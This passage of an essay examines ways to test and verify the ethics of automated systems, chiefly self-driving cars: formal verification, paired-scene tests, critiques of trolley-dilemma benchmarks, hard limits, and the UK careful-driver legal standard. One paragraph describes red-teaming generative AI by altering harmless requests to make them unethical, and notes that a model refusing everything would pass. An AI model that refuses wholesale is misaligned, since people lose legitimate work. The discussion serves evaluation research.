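Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some stated property. Dennis and Fisher distinguish mistakes in programming a set of rules from mistakes in writing rules that reflect our values. Verification catches the first kind. But an engineer could prove that a planner always takes the path with the least vehicle damage, and the proof would be valid even if that path hit a pedestrian.

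Verification can catch a bad definition or rule only by checking it against a separate requirement. GenEth's rule, for example, would fail such a requirement in the child scene. Somebody still has to think of each requirement and define its terms.

In *Ethics Testing*, Tan, Wang and Li (2026) propose a method for testing AI systems that generate text, code or images. The tester alters a harmless request by a rule that introduces something unethical, such as renaming part of a computer program "genocide", and checks whether the system still complies. A list of recognised harms guides the alterations and shows which kinds of harm remain untested. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that testers lack an "oracle", a dependable way to decide whether an output is correct. Their basic test also has the care robot's problem, because a system that refused everything would pass.

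A version for cars could partly avoid the need for an oracle. The tester runs a scene with a bale of hay in the road, then again with a pedestrian in the same place. The tester doesn't need to know the ideal path in either run, only that the car should do more to avoid the pedestrian than the bale. A planner that minimised vehicle damage would do less to avoid the pedestrian, so it would fail the test.

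### Why a dilemma makes a poor benchmark

Researchers often test machine ethics with trolley problems and similar dilemmas. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that this misuses the dilemmas. An image benchmark compares a program's answer with what the picture shows, but a benchmark based on the Moral Machine survey would compare a car's choice with the one most people preferred. It would therefore measure agreement with public opinion rather than how ethical the choice is.

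LaCroix also thinks researchers have misunderstood what dilemmas are for. Philosophers use them as thought experiments, and a dilemma may have no obviously correct answer to score a machine against. Awad said the survey was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. But a month after publishing the results, he and two co-authors proposed using the data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote.

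The argument is convincing for dilemmas but weaker for easy cases. If a definition leads a car to hit a pedestrian rather than a bale of hay, the definition is wrong. Easy cases can therefore rule definitions out, but passing them proves little, especially if the designers built the definition from the same cases, as was true of most questions in GenEth's Ethical Turing Test.

Scenario tests are also limited because they usually record only what the car does. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues that trustworthiness involves more than behaviour, because an agent should also understand the norms that apply to it and take them into account. A car that steers round a child may have recognised a child, or it may have detected an object that would dent the bonnet, and its path would be the same either way. The difference would matter if the car could avoid the child only by hitting a wall.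 Testers can learn more by checking the car's logs as well as its path, as investigators did after the death in Tempe.

Scenario tests are also a weak way to rule out rare failures. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives one failure per 100 million hours as the sort of rate safety-critical systems must meet. A company would need about 300 million hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence from driving alone, which is 34,000 years of non-stop driving for one car. A simulator can supply the hours, but only in scenes that somebody has modelled.

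### When no definition passes

If every available definition fails, a designer can restrict where the system operates. A definition that leaves out pedestrians is much less dangerous on a motorway than outside a school. But people sometimes walk on motorways, usually because their car has broken down, so the restriction only makes the omitted case rarer.

Handing the hard decisions to a person is often less safe than it sounds. The doctors who reviewed the health program's choices corrected little of its bias, and the operator in Tempe was watching her phone. Even an attentive driver can't make a considered moral choice in half a second. Handing over a decision works best when the person has time to think, as there usually is in a hospital.

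Hard limits can protect people from a bad score, because the system must obey them even when breaking them would raise the score. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for military robots that vetoes any attack that breaks the laws of war or the rules of engagement. But the limits also contain words that need defining. One rule of engagement for Kosovo allowed soldiers to use minimum force against someone about to commit an act that would endanger life, if there was no other way to prevent it. A robot would need to judge what the person intended before it could apply the rule.

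The remaining option is not to deploy the system. One expert whom Milford and colleagues interviewed said that people should "stop the technology" if it could not make such dilemmas very rare.

Sharkey recommends keeping robots out of any situation that demands moral competence, meaning one in which the robot would have to interpret what people are doing and there is no single correct answer. Her examples include weapons that choose whom to kill, robot nannies, and a robot bartender deciding whether to serve somebody. She thinks people can tell that leaving children with a robot nanny is a bad idea without trying it, and she expects developers to be more eager to show a robot's strengths than to find its limits. If a robot causes harm, the people who chose to put it in that situation are responsible.

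The main reply is that people do these jobs badly too. Arkin argues that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, because they would not need to protect themselves and emotions would not cloud their judgment. Milford and colleagues cite an estimate that automated vehicles could prevent 1.2 million road deaths. About that many people die on the world's roads each year, so the estimate holds only if automated vehicles hardly ever kill anyone. But preventing even a tenth of those deaths would be a strong reason to allow automated vehicles.

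Sharkey's case seems stronger for nannies and weapons than for cars. She doubts that an autopilot makes an ethical decision when it lands a plane smoothly, because it needs to understand only its physical surroundings, not a social situation. The same is true of much of driving, though working out whether a hesitating pedestrian wants to cross does require social understanding. Sharkey was also writing in 2017, and AI systems have become far better at interpreting social situations since then. Developers would have to show whether a particular system is now good enough for a particular job.

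### The careful and competent driver

A law can set a safety standard without defining harm with a formula. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

British courts already apply a similar standard to people. Someone commits careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Parliament didn't have to list every way of driving badly, because a court can apply the standard to situations nobody foresaw. No competent and careful driver would run over a child to stay in lane, so the standard covers that case without needing a clause or weight for it.

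As with a "reasonable" speed, the drawback is that an engineer still has to turn the standard into numbers, and may not find out until after a crash whether a court or regulator thinks those numbers meet it. The comparison is also ambiguous, because a car could have fewer crashes than careful drivers do and still occasionally do something no careful driver would, such as setting off with a person trapped underneath. The principles will need to make clear whether such behavior is acceptable if the car's average record is good.

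In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to write the principles, and it set the second half of 2027 as its target for bringing the full Act into effect. Manufacturers will still use proxies inside their software, but the legal test applies to how safely the vehicle drives. A company whose car had hit a pedestrian could not meet that test by pointing out that the software had scored the harm as 0.
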